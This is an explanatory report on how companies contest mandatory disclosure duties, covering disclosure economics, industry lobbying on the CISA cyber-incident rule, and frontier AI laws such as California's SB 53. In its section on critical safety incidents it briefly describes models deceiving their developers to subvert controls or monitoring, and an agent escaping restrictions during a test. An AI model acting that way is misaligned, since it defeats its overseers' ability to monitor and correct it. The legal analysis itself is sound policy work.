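# How companies respond to mandatory disclosure duties and contest their scope, from earlier industries to frontier AI

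## What is a disclosure duty, and which parts of it can be disputed?

A disclosure duty is a legal requirement to give specified information to a regulator, the public or both. Such duties require drug makers to report side effects, listed companies to publish their accounts, and factories to declare the chemicals they release. They mostly leave a company free to carry on with its business. Legislators tend to impose them when a company knows far more about a danger than the state does, and when nobody yet knows enough to write detailed safety rules.

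Frontier AI, meaning the largest and most capable general-purpose models, fits that description. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) gives roughly this rationale for California's law: the companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies then check the claims. Those checks can only be as good as the material the companies hand over. A company that dislikes such a law therefore has little need to defy it, because it can file something and argue that the law requires no more. This is a scope dispute, which is a disagreement about who must report, what event triggers a report, what the report must contain or who may see it.

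### Six parts of a duty

A hypothetical law requires any chemical plant with more than 100 workers to report a spill of more than 50 liters of toxic liquid to the state health office within three days. The report must give the substance and the quantity, and the office then posts it online. A lawyer for the plant could dispute six parts of this duty.

The most basic dispute is over who must report. A plant with 90 employees and 30 agency workers can argue that agency workers do not count, which would make it too small for the law to cover. Companies can also dispute the trigger, which is the event or threshold that makes a report due. If 30 liters leak on Monday and another 30 leak from the same valve on Tuesday, the plant can treat them as two spills, each too small to report.

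If the plant does report the leak, the dispute may move to the report's content. For example, the plant may declare 60 liters of "an industrial solvent" but leave out the compound's name, because a rival could use the name to work out the plant's process. The dispute may also concern the deadline. A three-day limit means little until the law defines when the three days begin. If a worker smells solvent on Monday but the laboratory confirms the leak on Friday, the plant will count from Friday.

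The plant may tell the health office everything and still dispute who else should see the report, asking the office to keep it from the neighbors. Finally, the two sides may disagree about how the plant must prove the quantity. The plant offers its shift manager's estimate, while the health office would like the flow-meter records or an outside engineer's measurement.

These disputes differ in how much information they remove from disclosure and in how visible they are. A plant that successfully argues that the duty doesn't cover it doesn't have to report under it, now or later. A plant that decides on its own that an event didn't trigger the duty doesn't report that event, and outsiders may never learn that there was anything to dispute. But if a report leaves out a compound's name, readers can see the omission and ask about it.

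### The laws that bind AI developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first state law of its kind. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat much of that text word for word. Dunne (2026) says the three appear to be deliberately coordinated. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats them as a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models in every state.

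Two other laws overlap with this set. California's AB 2013 concerns training data, and the European Union's AI Act places duties on anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market.

| Law | In force | Threshold | Recipients | Incident report due | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | More than 10^26 computing operations; fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Public; Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
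| California AB 2013 | January 1, 2026 | No size threshold; generative AI offered to Californians | Public | None | None in the statute itself |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | As SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Public; new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | As SB 53 | Public; emergency management agency; Attorney General | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
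| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 | All such models; fuller duties for "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations | AI Office; national authorities; companies that build on the model; public | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

AB 2013 requires developers to post a high-level summary of the data used to develop a generative AI system. The summary must state, among other things, the sources or owners of the data sets and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. The statute does not define "high-level", so the required content is the part of the duty most open to dispute.

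The European duties distinguish more finely between audiences. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, a provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give different information to companies that build on its model, and publish a summary of its training content. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the provider to assess risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission received in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Its signatories send their safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, and publish summaries only where doing so helps to address systemic risk. The American state laws require developers to publish the framework on their websites. Despite these differences, *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies,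 a Washington research institute, finds an emerging consensus across these regimes on implementing and publishing safety frameworks.

*With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the differences among the American states as "minor but meaningful". Most of them concern the parts of a duty that a company might otherwise contest.

Companies can dispute when the deadline starts, for example. California gives developers 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident, and a developer could say that it had discovered nothing while its engineers were still reading the logs. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns enough facts to establish a reasonable belief that one has. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test. Under either of these laws, a company can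 still argue about what was reasonable, but it can't gain time simply by postponing its conclusion.

SB 53 requires a framework that "describes" the developer's approach, while New York requires one that describes it "in detail". New York's law doesn't define "in detail", but the state's new office can write rules and may consider extra reporting requirements, so it could define the phrase. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions of who is covered, and the legislature decides whether to make them.

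The state laws differ in the proof of compliance they require. From 2028, Illinois requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the framework and transparency rules. Neither party may hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid note-taking or require the auditor to read them on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. California and New York require no such audit. Their laws require a large developer to describe how it uses outside evaluators and state how far they were involved with a given model, and a developer that used none could comply by saying so.

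New York and Illinois also deal with the problem of knowing who must report. Both states require large developers to file a disclosure statement naming the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts, and publish a list of those that have filed. Failure to file costs $1,000 a day.

In all three states, a developer that passes the computing threshold but earns less than $500 million must publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents. Yet the clauses that set the million-dollar penalties name only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that breaches these duties does not face those penalties.

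### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. Large frontier developers, which have additional duties, are those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A frontier developer that first exceeds that amount in 2026 therefore takes on the additional duties in 2027.

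The main duty of a large developer is to write and publish a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The statute defines that risk narrowly. The developer's model must be able to contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. It must do so in one of three ways:

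- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The framework must cover ten topics. Five concern the assessment: the standards the developer follows, the thresholds at which it judges a capability dangerous, the safeguards it applies, the review before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company, and the role of outside assessors. The other five are updates to the framework, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the response to critical safety incidents, internal governance, and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer must review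 the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

SB 53 does not specify what the framework must promise. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards and has developers explain whether and how they manage these risks. But the company must then follow its own framework and can be penalized if it does not. This gives the public a commitment that the Attorney General can enforce, but it also gives the company a reason to keep that commitment general.

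A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Every frontier developer must include seven basic facts, such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their frameworks. A system card, the account of tests and safeguards that developers already publish with many models, can serve as the report. Developers can affect whether a report is due in two ways. First, they describe in their own frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial. Second, "deploy" means making the model available to a third party, other than mainly for development or evaluation, so a model that stays inside the company doesn't require a report.

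For those models, large developers must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. In New York, the state office must agree to any alternative schedule. Cal OES's reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, directs developers to a confidential portal for these summaries and for incident reports. Members of the public can also report incidents there.

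Developers may redact the documents they publish, chiefly the framework and the transparency report, where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. A trade secret is information that is valuable because rivals do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and its justification, and keep the unredacted original for five years. The description is required only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so a company can argue that a full explanation would reveal the secret. The developer makes the first judgment of what is necessary, and no clause requires the state to approve redactions in advance or the developer to file the original with the state. If the Attorney General thinks a redaction is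 excessive, the remedy is to sue on the ground that the published document does not comply.

The other rule exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and reports from employees from the California Public Records Act, which lets citizens and journalists request state documents. A newspaper that suspects a company of not reporting an incident therefore cannot check with a records request. The legislature's stated reason was that such material could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The state may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, federal authorities and other agencies. Starting on January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also produce an annual report on incidents, using anonymized and aggregated information.

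### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The trigger for an incident report is a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois copied California's definition, so its wording now decides what developers must report in all three states. It covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results. This requires actual harm.
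2. A catastrophic risk materializes and harm results. This too requires actual harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury follows. Again the harm must have happened.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This requires no injury and no damage.

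The injury requirement, which legislators added to some categories late in the bill's passage, excludes events that most people would expect such a law to cover. If a foreign intelligence service copied the complete weights of a frontier model and nobody was hurt, the theft alone would not meet the definition. Under the European Code of Practice, exfiltration of model weights is a serious cybersecurity breach, and signatories should submit a first report within five days. The whistleblower provisions in California's Labor Code use a slightly wider version of the definition, in which property damage from stolen weights is enough. That version helps determine which employees are protected, but it does not widen what the company must report.

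The scope of "harm from a catastrophic risk" is also unclear, because the definition requires a risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage but sets no minimum for the harm that results. It could be read to require a report only after a disaster on that scale, or to also cover a failed attack that injured three people but could have killed hundreds.

Deception by a model is the only trigger that can work as an early warning, and it carries the most conditions. A developer can dispute whether the model deceived anyone or merely made an error, whether the developer's own controls were the target, and whether the behavior fell outside the evaluation. A test of hacking skill is not obviously "designed to elicit" deception of the company running it, so it is unclear whether an agent that escapes its restrictions during such a test falls outside the evaluation. The developer can also dispute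 whether the increase in catastrophic risk was material, and it is usually best placed to measure that increase. The company that would have to file the report makes the first decision on each of these points, using evidence that may be available to no one else.

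## Why would a company comply and still withhold?

Two economists argued in 1981 that a company that alone holds the evidence gains nothing by withholding bad news, because outsiders will treat its silence as bad news. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the argument with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say as little as he likes but may not lie. If he says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", they conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have earned more by saying so. The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

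*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) analyzes a game that applies to salesmen and buyers and to regulated firms and their regulators. The party making the decision responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that the other side withholds only very unfavorable information, so the informed party's best reply is to disclose everything. Economists call this result unraveling. If companies and regulators behaved this way, a disclosure duty would add little to a ban on lying.

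The argument holds only if disclosure costs nothing and outsiders can check what the company discloses, know that it has the information, and notice when it stays silent. Grossman gives an example of a claim that outsiders can't check, a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. The last condition fails for incident reports under SB 53 because they are confidential. Investors can't tell a developer that reported nothing from one that reported five incidents, so they have no reason to think worse of the first.

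### When silence pays

Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) drops the assumption that disclosure is free. The cost may be the expense of producing and verifying the information, or the advantage that rivals gain from reading it. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, gives the condition for the company that is indifferent between speaking and staying silent:

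T − c = E[x | x ≤ T]

Here x is a company's value, c is the cost of disclosure, and T is the value at which a company is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. The left side is what a company with value T keeps after disclosing. The right side is the average value of all companies at or below T, which is what investors will pay for a company that stays silent.

Suppose company values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, disclosure costs c, and companies worth less than T stay silent. Investors pay T/2 for each silent company, which is their average value. A company worth exactly T does equally well by disclosing, which leaves it T − c, or by staying silent, so T = 2c. If disclosure costs 0.1, the fifth of companies worth less than 0.2 stay silent, and investors pay 0.1 for each. A company worth 0.15 would keep only 0.05 if it disclosed, so it prefers silence. Investors pay the right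 price on average, but they can't tell a company worth 0.02 from one worth 0.19. Once the cost reaches 0.5, no company discloses.

Smith notes that the "price" can stand for any action by the audience, such as a regulator's decision about how closely to inspect a plant.

A company can also benefit from withholding information when disclosing it would cost nothing. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose disclosure would not affect the company's future earnings. One answer is that outsiders may not know whether the managers have it. Some companies don't have it and can't prove that they don't, so a company with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them.

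In the same example, suppose a quarter of companies know nothing about their own value. The informed companies will then stay silent if they are worth less than 1/3. Half of the silent group is uninformed companies, worth 1/2 on average, and the other half is companies hiding bad news, worth 1/6 on average. Investors pay the average of the two, 1/3, for a silent company. Even if only one company in a hundred is uninformed, informed companies worth less than about 0.09 will still stay silent.

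If Verrecchia is right, companies will withhold mainly what rivals could use. Smith cites one such pattern, that firms frequently redact the contracts they must file with the US securities regulator. If Dye is right, companies will stay silent where outsiders can't tell whether anyone ran a test or investigated an event. A rule that made companies list their tests would then lead them to disclose results too, even if it didn't require them to.

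### What a legal duty changes

A duty to disclose makes withholding more expensive, but some companies may still withhold. Dye (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, compares such duties to speed limits, which some drivers break. Companies still weigh the costs and benefits because enforcement is imperfect and penalties are limited. In the simplest case, a company withholds if it saves more by staying silent than the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

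That chance depends on whether the authorities discover the omission and whether they can then establish that the law required the missing information. Clear wording helps with the second. Suppose that a law requires all the companies in the example to disclose, and that the owners of a silent company must pay a fine of 0.2. The regulator discovers half of all omissions. If the wording is so clear that every discovery leads to a fine, the expected fine is 0.1, the same as the cost of disclosure, and no company gains from silence. If the wording is vague enough for courts to accept the company's reading half the time, the expected fine drops to 0.05. The threshold becomes 2 × (0.1 − 0.05), or 0.1, and a tenth of the companies go silent again, even though the fine and the number of inspectors are the same.

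Legislators could double the fine to offset the vague wording, but California's maximum penalty is small for a large frontier developer. Vague wording can also increase disclosure, because a cautious company that is unsure what the law requires may report more than it has to, particularly if reporting has few drawbacks.

Tougher enforcement can also reduce disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, studies a seller who must compensate buyers if they find out that he withheld an estimate of the asset's value. As the damages or the chance of detection rise, the seller discloses less often, plausibly because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset when the seller has disclosed nothing. A civil penalty paid to the state does not compensate buyers, so the AI laws should not have this problem.

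Dahm, González and Porteiro find that stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages companies from looking for information. A company that never runs a test has no results to report or withhold. Similarly, if a duty starts when a developer "discovers" an incident, the developer may avoid it by not looking for incidents, unless the law also requires the developer to look.

How much a company withholds also depends on how important information must be before the company has to disclose it. US securities law sets this threshold at "material" information, roughly what a reasonable investor would consider important. Dye finds that raising a very low threshold leads companies to withhold more, because they can now omit some news without penalty. Raising an already high threshold leads them to withhold less, because investors become more suspicious of silence and pay less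 for silent companies. This second effect depends on an audience that can see when a company is silent, so where reports are confidential, a higher threshold should mean fewer reports.

### Five responses to a rule

Companies can do more than disclose or stay silent. *Strategic Responses to Institutional Processes* (1991), by the management scholar Christine Oliver, distinguishes five responses to outside pressure, from most passive to most active. The chemical plant with the leaking valve could use any of them.

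| Response | Meaning | What the plant might do |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiesce | Follow the rule | Report the spill on time, with the compound's name and the quantity |
| Compromise | Bargain, or meet part of the rule | Give the health office the name on condition that it stays off the website |
| Avoid | Conceal a failure to conform, or escape the rule's reach | Report "an industrial solvent", or move the tanks to a contractor with 90 workers |
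| Defy | Ignore or openly challenge the rule | Refuse to file and sue to overturn the law |
| Manipulate | Change the rule or influence those who apply it | Lobby for a higher trigger than 50 liters |

Compromise often leads to negotiated partial disclosure, in which the company reveals part of what the other side sought and withholds the rest. A statute, a settlement or an agency's practice can create this arrangement. Avoidance includes symbolic compliance, in which the company meets the form of a rule but withholds the information the rule was meant to produce. A company may also combine responses, for example by filing a report with little detail while lobbying for a narrower law.

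Oliver also proposed conditions that make each response more likely. She expected more resistance when a rule conflicts with an organization's goals, limits its discretion or has little legal force behind it, and less when the organization depends heavily on whoever imposes the rule. If she is right, a developer is likely to accept the parts of a disclosure law that match what it already publishes, and to fight or evade the parts that would expose its methods or delay a release.

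### How company practice becomes the standard

A company can comply symbolically without deciding to hide anything. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) and later in *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman uses American employers' response to civil rights law to explain how this happens. The law banned discrimination at work but did not make clear what employers had to do to comply. Employers created visible structures, such as equal-opportunity offices, written policies and internal complaint procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers spread these from one company to the next, until a responsible employer was expected to have them.

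Judges then began to treat the structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without examining whether they worked. Employers had thus helped define the standard courts applied to them. Edelman called this the endogeneity of law, meaning that organizations partly shape the content of the laws that regulate them.

The same process could occur under disclosure duties that specify little about content. Under SB 53, for example, large developers write their own frameworks and can reuse their system cards as transparency reports. If Edelman is right, developers' documents will become similar in structure, and regulators will come to accept the common format as proof of compliance whether or not it informs anyone. Similar documents alone would not confirm this, because companies may also copy a format that works well. A stricter test is whether a regulator or court ever rejects a document that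 follows common practice but omits what the law was meant to reveal.

### Hiding information in plain sight

A company can also frustrate a regulator by disclosing too much. Wendy Wagner, a scholar of administrative law, describes the problem in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). Before an American agency makes a rule, it must consider the evidence and comments it receives, and a court may overturn the rule if the agency ignored a significant objection. Commenters have little reason to keep their submissions short. Companies with large technical staffs can send far more than officials can easily review, and groups with fewer resources struggle to take part. Wagner calls the resulting influence "information capture".

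In one version of Milgrom's sales game, the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, and the salesman reports the most favorable ones. The buyer knows this and assumes that every unreported fact is no better than the worst one he heard, but he doesn't learn what those facts are. His skepticism protects him from overpaying on average but no longer makes the salesman disclose everything.

A company under a legal duty may not be free to choose which facts it discloses, but it can decide which go in the summary and which go deep in the report. If companies deliberately overload readers, their reports should grow longer while the worst results become harder to find. Length alone is weak evidence, since a company that fears a penalty for omissions will also write long reports. Refusing to provide an index, a summary of adverse findings or searchable data is stronger evidence, because each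 would take little effort to provide.

### When full disclosure pays

Companies disclose more bad news than the simple models predict. Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who found that these models could not explain how often managers issue forecasts of bad results. In the models, managers care only about the current share price. In practice, they may also want a reputation for openness, which makes their good news more believable later, or fear a lawsuit if bad news comes out late.

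Competition can also favor openness. Smith distinguishes news that would encourage rivals, such as strong demand for a product they also sell, from news that would discourage them, such as a company's own technical lead. A company has reason to hide news that would encourage rivals. It gains from revealing news that would discourage them, because investors pay more and competitors produce less.

Economists disagree about what shareholders would choose before anyone knows whether the news will be good or bad. In Verrecchia's model, disclosure costs money and leaves the average share price unchanged, so, as Smith points out, the company would prefer to commit to never disclosing. Dye reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for a company that must also decide how much to invest, because it invests less and is worth less when it expects investors to have to guess its value more often. The conclusions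 differ because investors' information affects the company's investment in Dye's model but only its share price in Verrecchia's.

Finally, a company may disclose to prevent stricter rules. In *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019) model firms threatened with regulation and find that they disclose more, but mostly just enough to deter it. Disclosure should therefore rise when a bill looks likely to pass and level off once the threat recedes. Deterrence also often requires some firms to disclose more than others. Each firm would rather leave the extra disclosure to a competitor, and Suijs and Wielhouwer suggest that this free-riding may be an important reason why self-regulation fails.

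## How are disclosure duties narrowed before they take effect?

Legislators often pass a disclosure duty in outline and leave an agency to define who must report and what they must report. A US federal agency normally publishes a draft rule for comment before issuing the final version. A company that persuades the agency to narrow a definition at this stage has no need to dispute it later.

### Whose comments change rules

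*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analyzed almost 1,700 comments on federal rules issued between 1994 and 2001. It found that only business commenters influenced the final text, and that their influence was greater when businesses filed a larger share of the comments. The Center for Progressive Reform, a research and advocacy group, describes the sample as 40 rules from four agencies responsible for workplaces, railroads and highways. Businesses filed 57% of the comments, governments 19% and other groups and individuals 22%.

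That study begins when the agency publishes its draft, but *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) starts earlier. It uses Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) logs of meetings, calls and letters to track 90 rules on toxic air pollution. Before publishing a draft, the EPA averaged 84 informal contacts per rule with industry and 0.7 with public interest groups. Those averages give a ratio of about 120 to 1, although the article reports 170 to 1.

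After the EPA published its draft rules, industry sent 81% of the comments. Industry took part in every rule, while public interest groups took part in fewer than half. The EPA made about 13 significant changes to the average rule in response to comments, and 83% of these changes weakened the rule. It rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one. After adopting the rules, the EPA revised about 70% of them at least once, and some of the revisions were stays or exemptions.

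These figures are rough. In its explanations, the EPA generally doesn't name the industry commenters behind a change, so Wagner and her colleagues assumed that industry wanted the weakening changes and public interest groups the strengthening ones. They couldn't reliably separate large changes from small ones, and their student coders agreed poorly on one measure, with a reliability score of 0.36. Some weakening changes may also have corrected mistakes. One EPA official quoted in the article said that without industry's help the agency would write "ridiculous" rules for processes it didn't understand.

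Rulemaking procedure may also favor cutting requirements over adding them. If a final rule adds a requirement that nobody could have expected from the draft, the agency may have to publish a second draft and take comments again, and deleting a requirement is less likely to trigger this. An agency that expects pressure therefore has a reason to include more in the draft than it needs. If it does, a high share of weakening changes would partly reflect the removal of those extra requirements.

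### The cyber-incident rule

The air-toxics rules limited pollution, but disclosure rules go through the same procedure. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became law in March 2022, requires companies in critical sectors to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. They report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and Congress left it to CISA to define which companies and incidents the law covers.

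CISA published its draft incident-reporting rule in April 2024. An organization in any of 16 sectors, from energy to food, would be a "covered entity" if it was too large to count as a small business or met a criterion specific to its sector. Covered entities would have to report any incident that caused a substantial loss of data or systems, seriously affected safety, disrupted their business, or involved unauthorized access through a cloud provider or another supplier. CISA estimated that the rule would cover 316,244 entities.

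Trade groups for technology companies and banks asked CISA to narrow its cyber incident reporting rule, as Bloomberg Tax's *Industry Warns Top Cyber Agency of Oversight Burdens in New Rules* (2024) reported. The National Association of Manufacturers also redrafted the rule's definitions. Its letter, Crain's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act Reporting Requirements* (2024), asked CISA to "drastically reduce" the number of entities and incidents covered. Under its proposal, only companies that own or operate particularly sensitive infrastructure would have to report, and small businesses among them would be exempt. A company would also count its workers separately for each critical line of business. In Crain's example, a company with 700 workers making farm machinery and 800 doing something else would fall below a threshold of 1,250.

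The manufacturers' redraft of "substantial cyber incident" would narrow the duty even more. It replaces "substantial" and "serious" with "critical" and counts only effects on systems or information that the critical infrastructure depends on. If hackers broke into a cloud provider and read a power company's personnel files, CISA's draft would require a report, but the manufacturers' version would not, because the power plant can run without those files.

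To show that the draft was too broad, Crain gave the examples of companies that make lawn tractors and barbers' scissors. The tractor makers are a fair example, but the scissors makers are not, because the industry code he cites for them begins with 332 and the draft's manufacturing criterion lists only codes beginning with 331, 333, 335 and 336.

Twenty-one associations, including the US Chamber of Commerce and the Edison Electric Institute, sent CISA a joint letter in October 2024, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act Implementation* (2024). They asked it to limit reports to incidents that directly affect a company's critical operations, "as determined by the owners and operators". This would let each company decide whether its own incidents must be reported. They also asked CISA to presume that a company had formed its "reasonable belief" in good faith unless there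 was evidence of unreasonable delay, which would make the 72-hour deadline harder to enforce.

The associations had support in Congress. Their letter quotes Senator Gary Peters, then chair of the Senate committee responsible for homeland security, who called the draft "overbroad". It also quotes Representative Yvette Clarke, CIRCIA's original sponsor, who said that Congress had not meant to make everyone report every incident. The associations also advised CISA that narrower definitions would help its rule survive in court after *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

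*CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) reports that participants again pressed for narrower definitions at public meetings in June 2026. Officials repeatedly asked for specific wording and objective criteria, but CISA has not said which requests it will accept. Fein and his colleagues, lawyers at Covington & Burling, expect the requirements to change little.

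So far companies have gained more from delay than from any redraft of the rule. The statute gave CISA 18 months from publication of the draft to finish the rule, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA missed the resulting deadline of October 2025. The final rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still pending on November 10, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). It is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). Until then, more than four years after Congress created the duty, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA. It isn't clear how much of the delay industry caused, since CISA also had hundreds of comments to answer.

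### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The first federal proposal to make frontier developers report regularly was never finalized. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, or planning to do so within six months, report every quarter on their training, security and safety test results. The proposal carried out an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked on his first day in office in January 2025. The revocation ended the Commerce Department's instruction to require these reports, whereas CISA still has to finish its rule because a statute requires one.

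In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a much stricter bill than the later SB 53. Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, and he asked a group of experts for advice. SB 53 followed in 2025 and focused on transparency.

| Provision | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
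|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent harm | Take reasonable care against unreasonable risks of critical harm | Publish a framework and follow it |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | None |
| Audit | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident report | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
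| Whistleblowers | Includes contractors and unpaid advisers working on critical risks | Employees only |

The companies objected to SB 1047 for different reasons. OpenAI opposed it in an August 2024 letter, saying that the federal government should regulate frontier safety and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. Meta objected that developers of open models would be held responsible for what other people did with their models. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, also opposed the bill, arguing that the law should punish misuse of AI rather than regulate its development.

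Anthropic's requests for changes to California's SB 1047 are the easiest to trace. The company offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. In July 2024 it asked them to drop a planned state agency for frontier models and to stop the state from penalizing developers before any harm had occurred. In August the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, removed the agency and restricted penalties imposed before harm. Anthropic then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It endorsed SB 53 a year later.

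The cuts made during SB 53's own passage are harder to attribute. A summer 2025 draft still required independent audits from 2030, but the final text does not. Trade groups such as TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they signed the European Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators weakened the law after lobbying by the technology industry. The order of events fits that explanation but doesn't show which company obtained which cut. In August 2026, however, OpenAI asked for a stricter SB 53.

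### Who may blow the whistle

Late amendments also narrowed SB 53's whistleblower protections, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The narrowing matters more than it might in another law because incident reports are confidential and an employee may be the only person who knows that one is missing.

Any employee may tell the authorities about a breach of SB 53, such as an incident that the company failed to report. But according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a danger that breaks no law. The statute does not make clear whether this means most of the security staff or only a small safety team. It also excludes contractors and outside evaluators,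 although developers often hire contractors to test their models for dangerous behavior.

The danger must also be catastrophic as the statute defines it, so an employee who reasonably feared that a model might kill 40 people would have no protection under this clause. New York's whistleblower law, by contrast, already protects employees who report a significant risk to a single person. A Californian company that retaliates faces a state fine of up to $10,000, and the employee can also sue for damages.

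The Institute still considers SB 53 a great improvement, because California previously protected only reports of illegal conduct. Large developers must now also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it about what they have done in response, and brief their boards every quarter.

### New York and Colorado

New York's RAISE Act started out closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed the prohibition and cut the penalties to up to $1 million and $3 million, but kept the 72-hour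 deadline for incident reports.

By then the technology industry was also spending on elections. A political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced in November 2025 that it would oppose the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the state assembly.

Colorado legislators came under pressure partly through the courts. They passed a narrower AI law in May 2026 while a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI was pending. The state's earlier act, from 2024, covered AI in decisions such as hiring and lending rather than catastrophic risk. Legislators had already postponed that act in 2025, so the suit can't be the only reason they narrowed the law.

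### Are the industry's reasons good ones?

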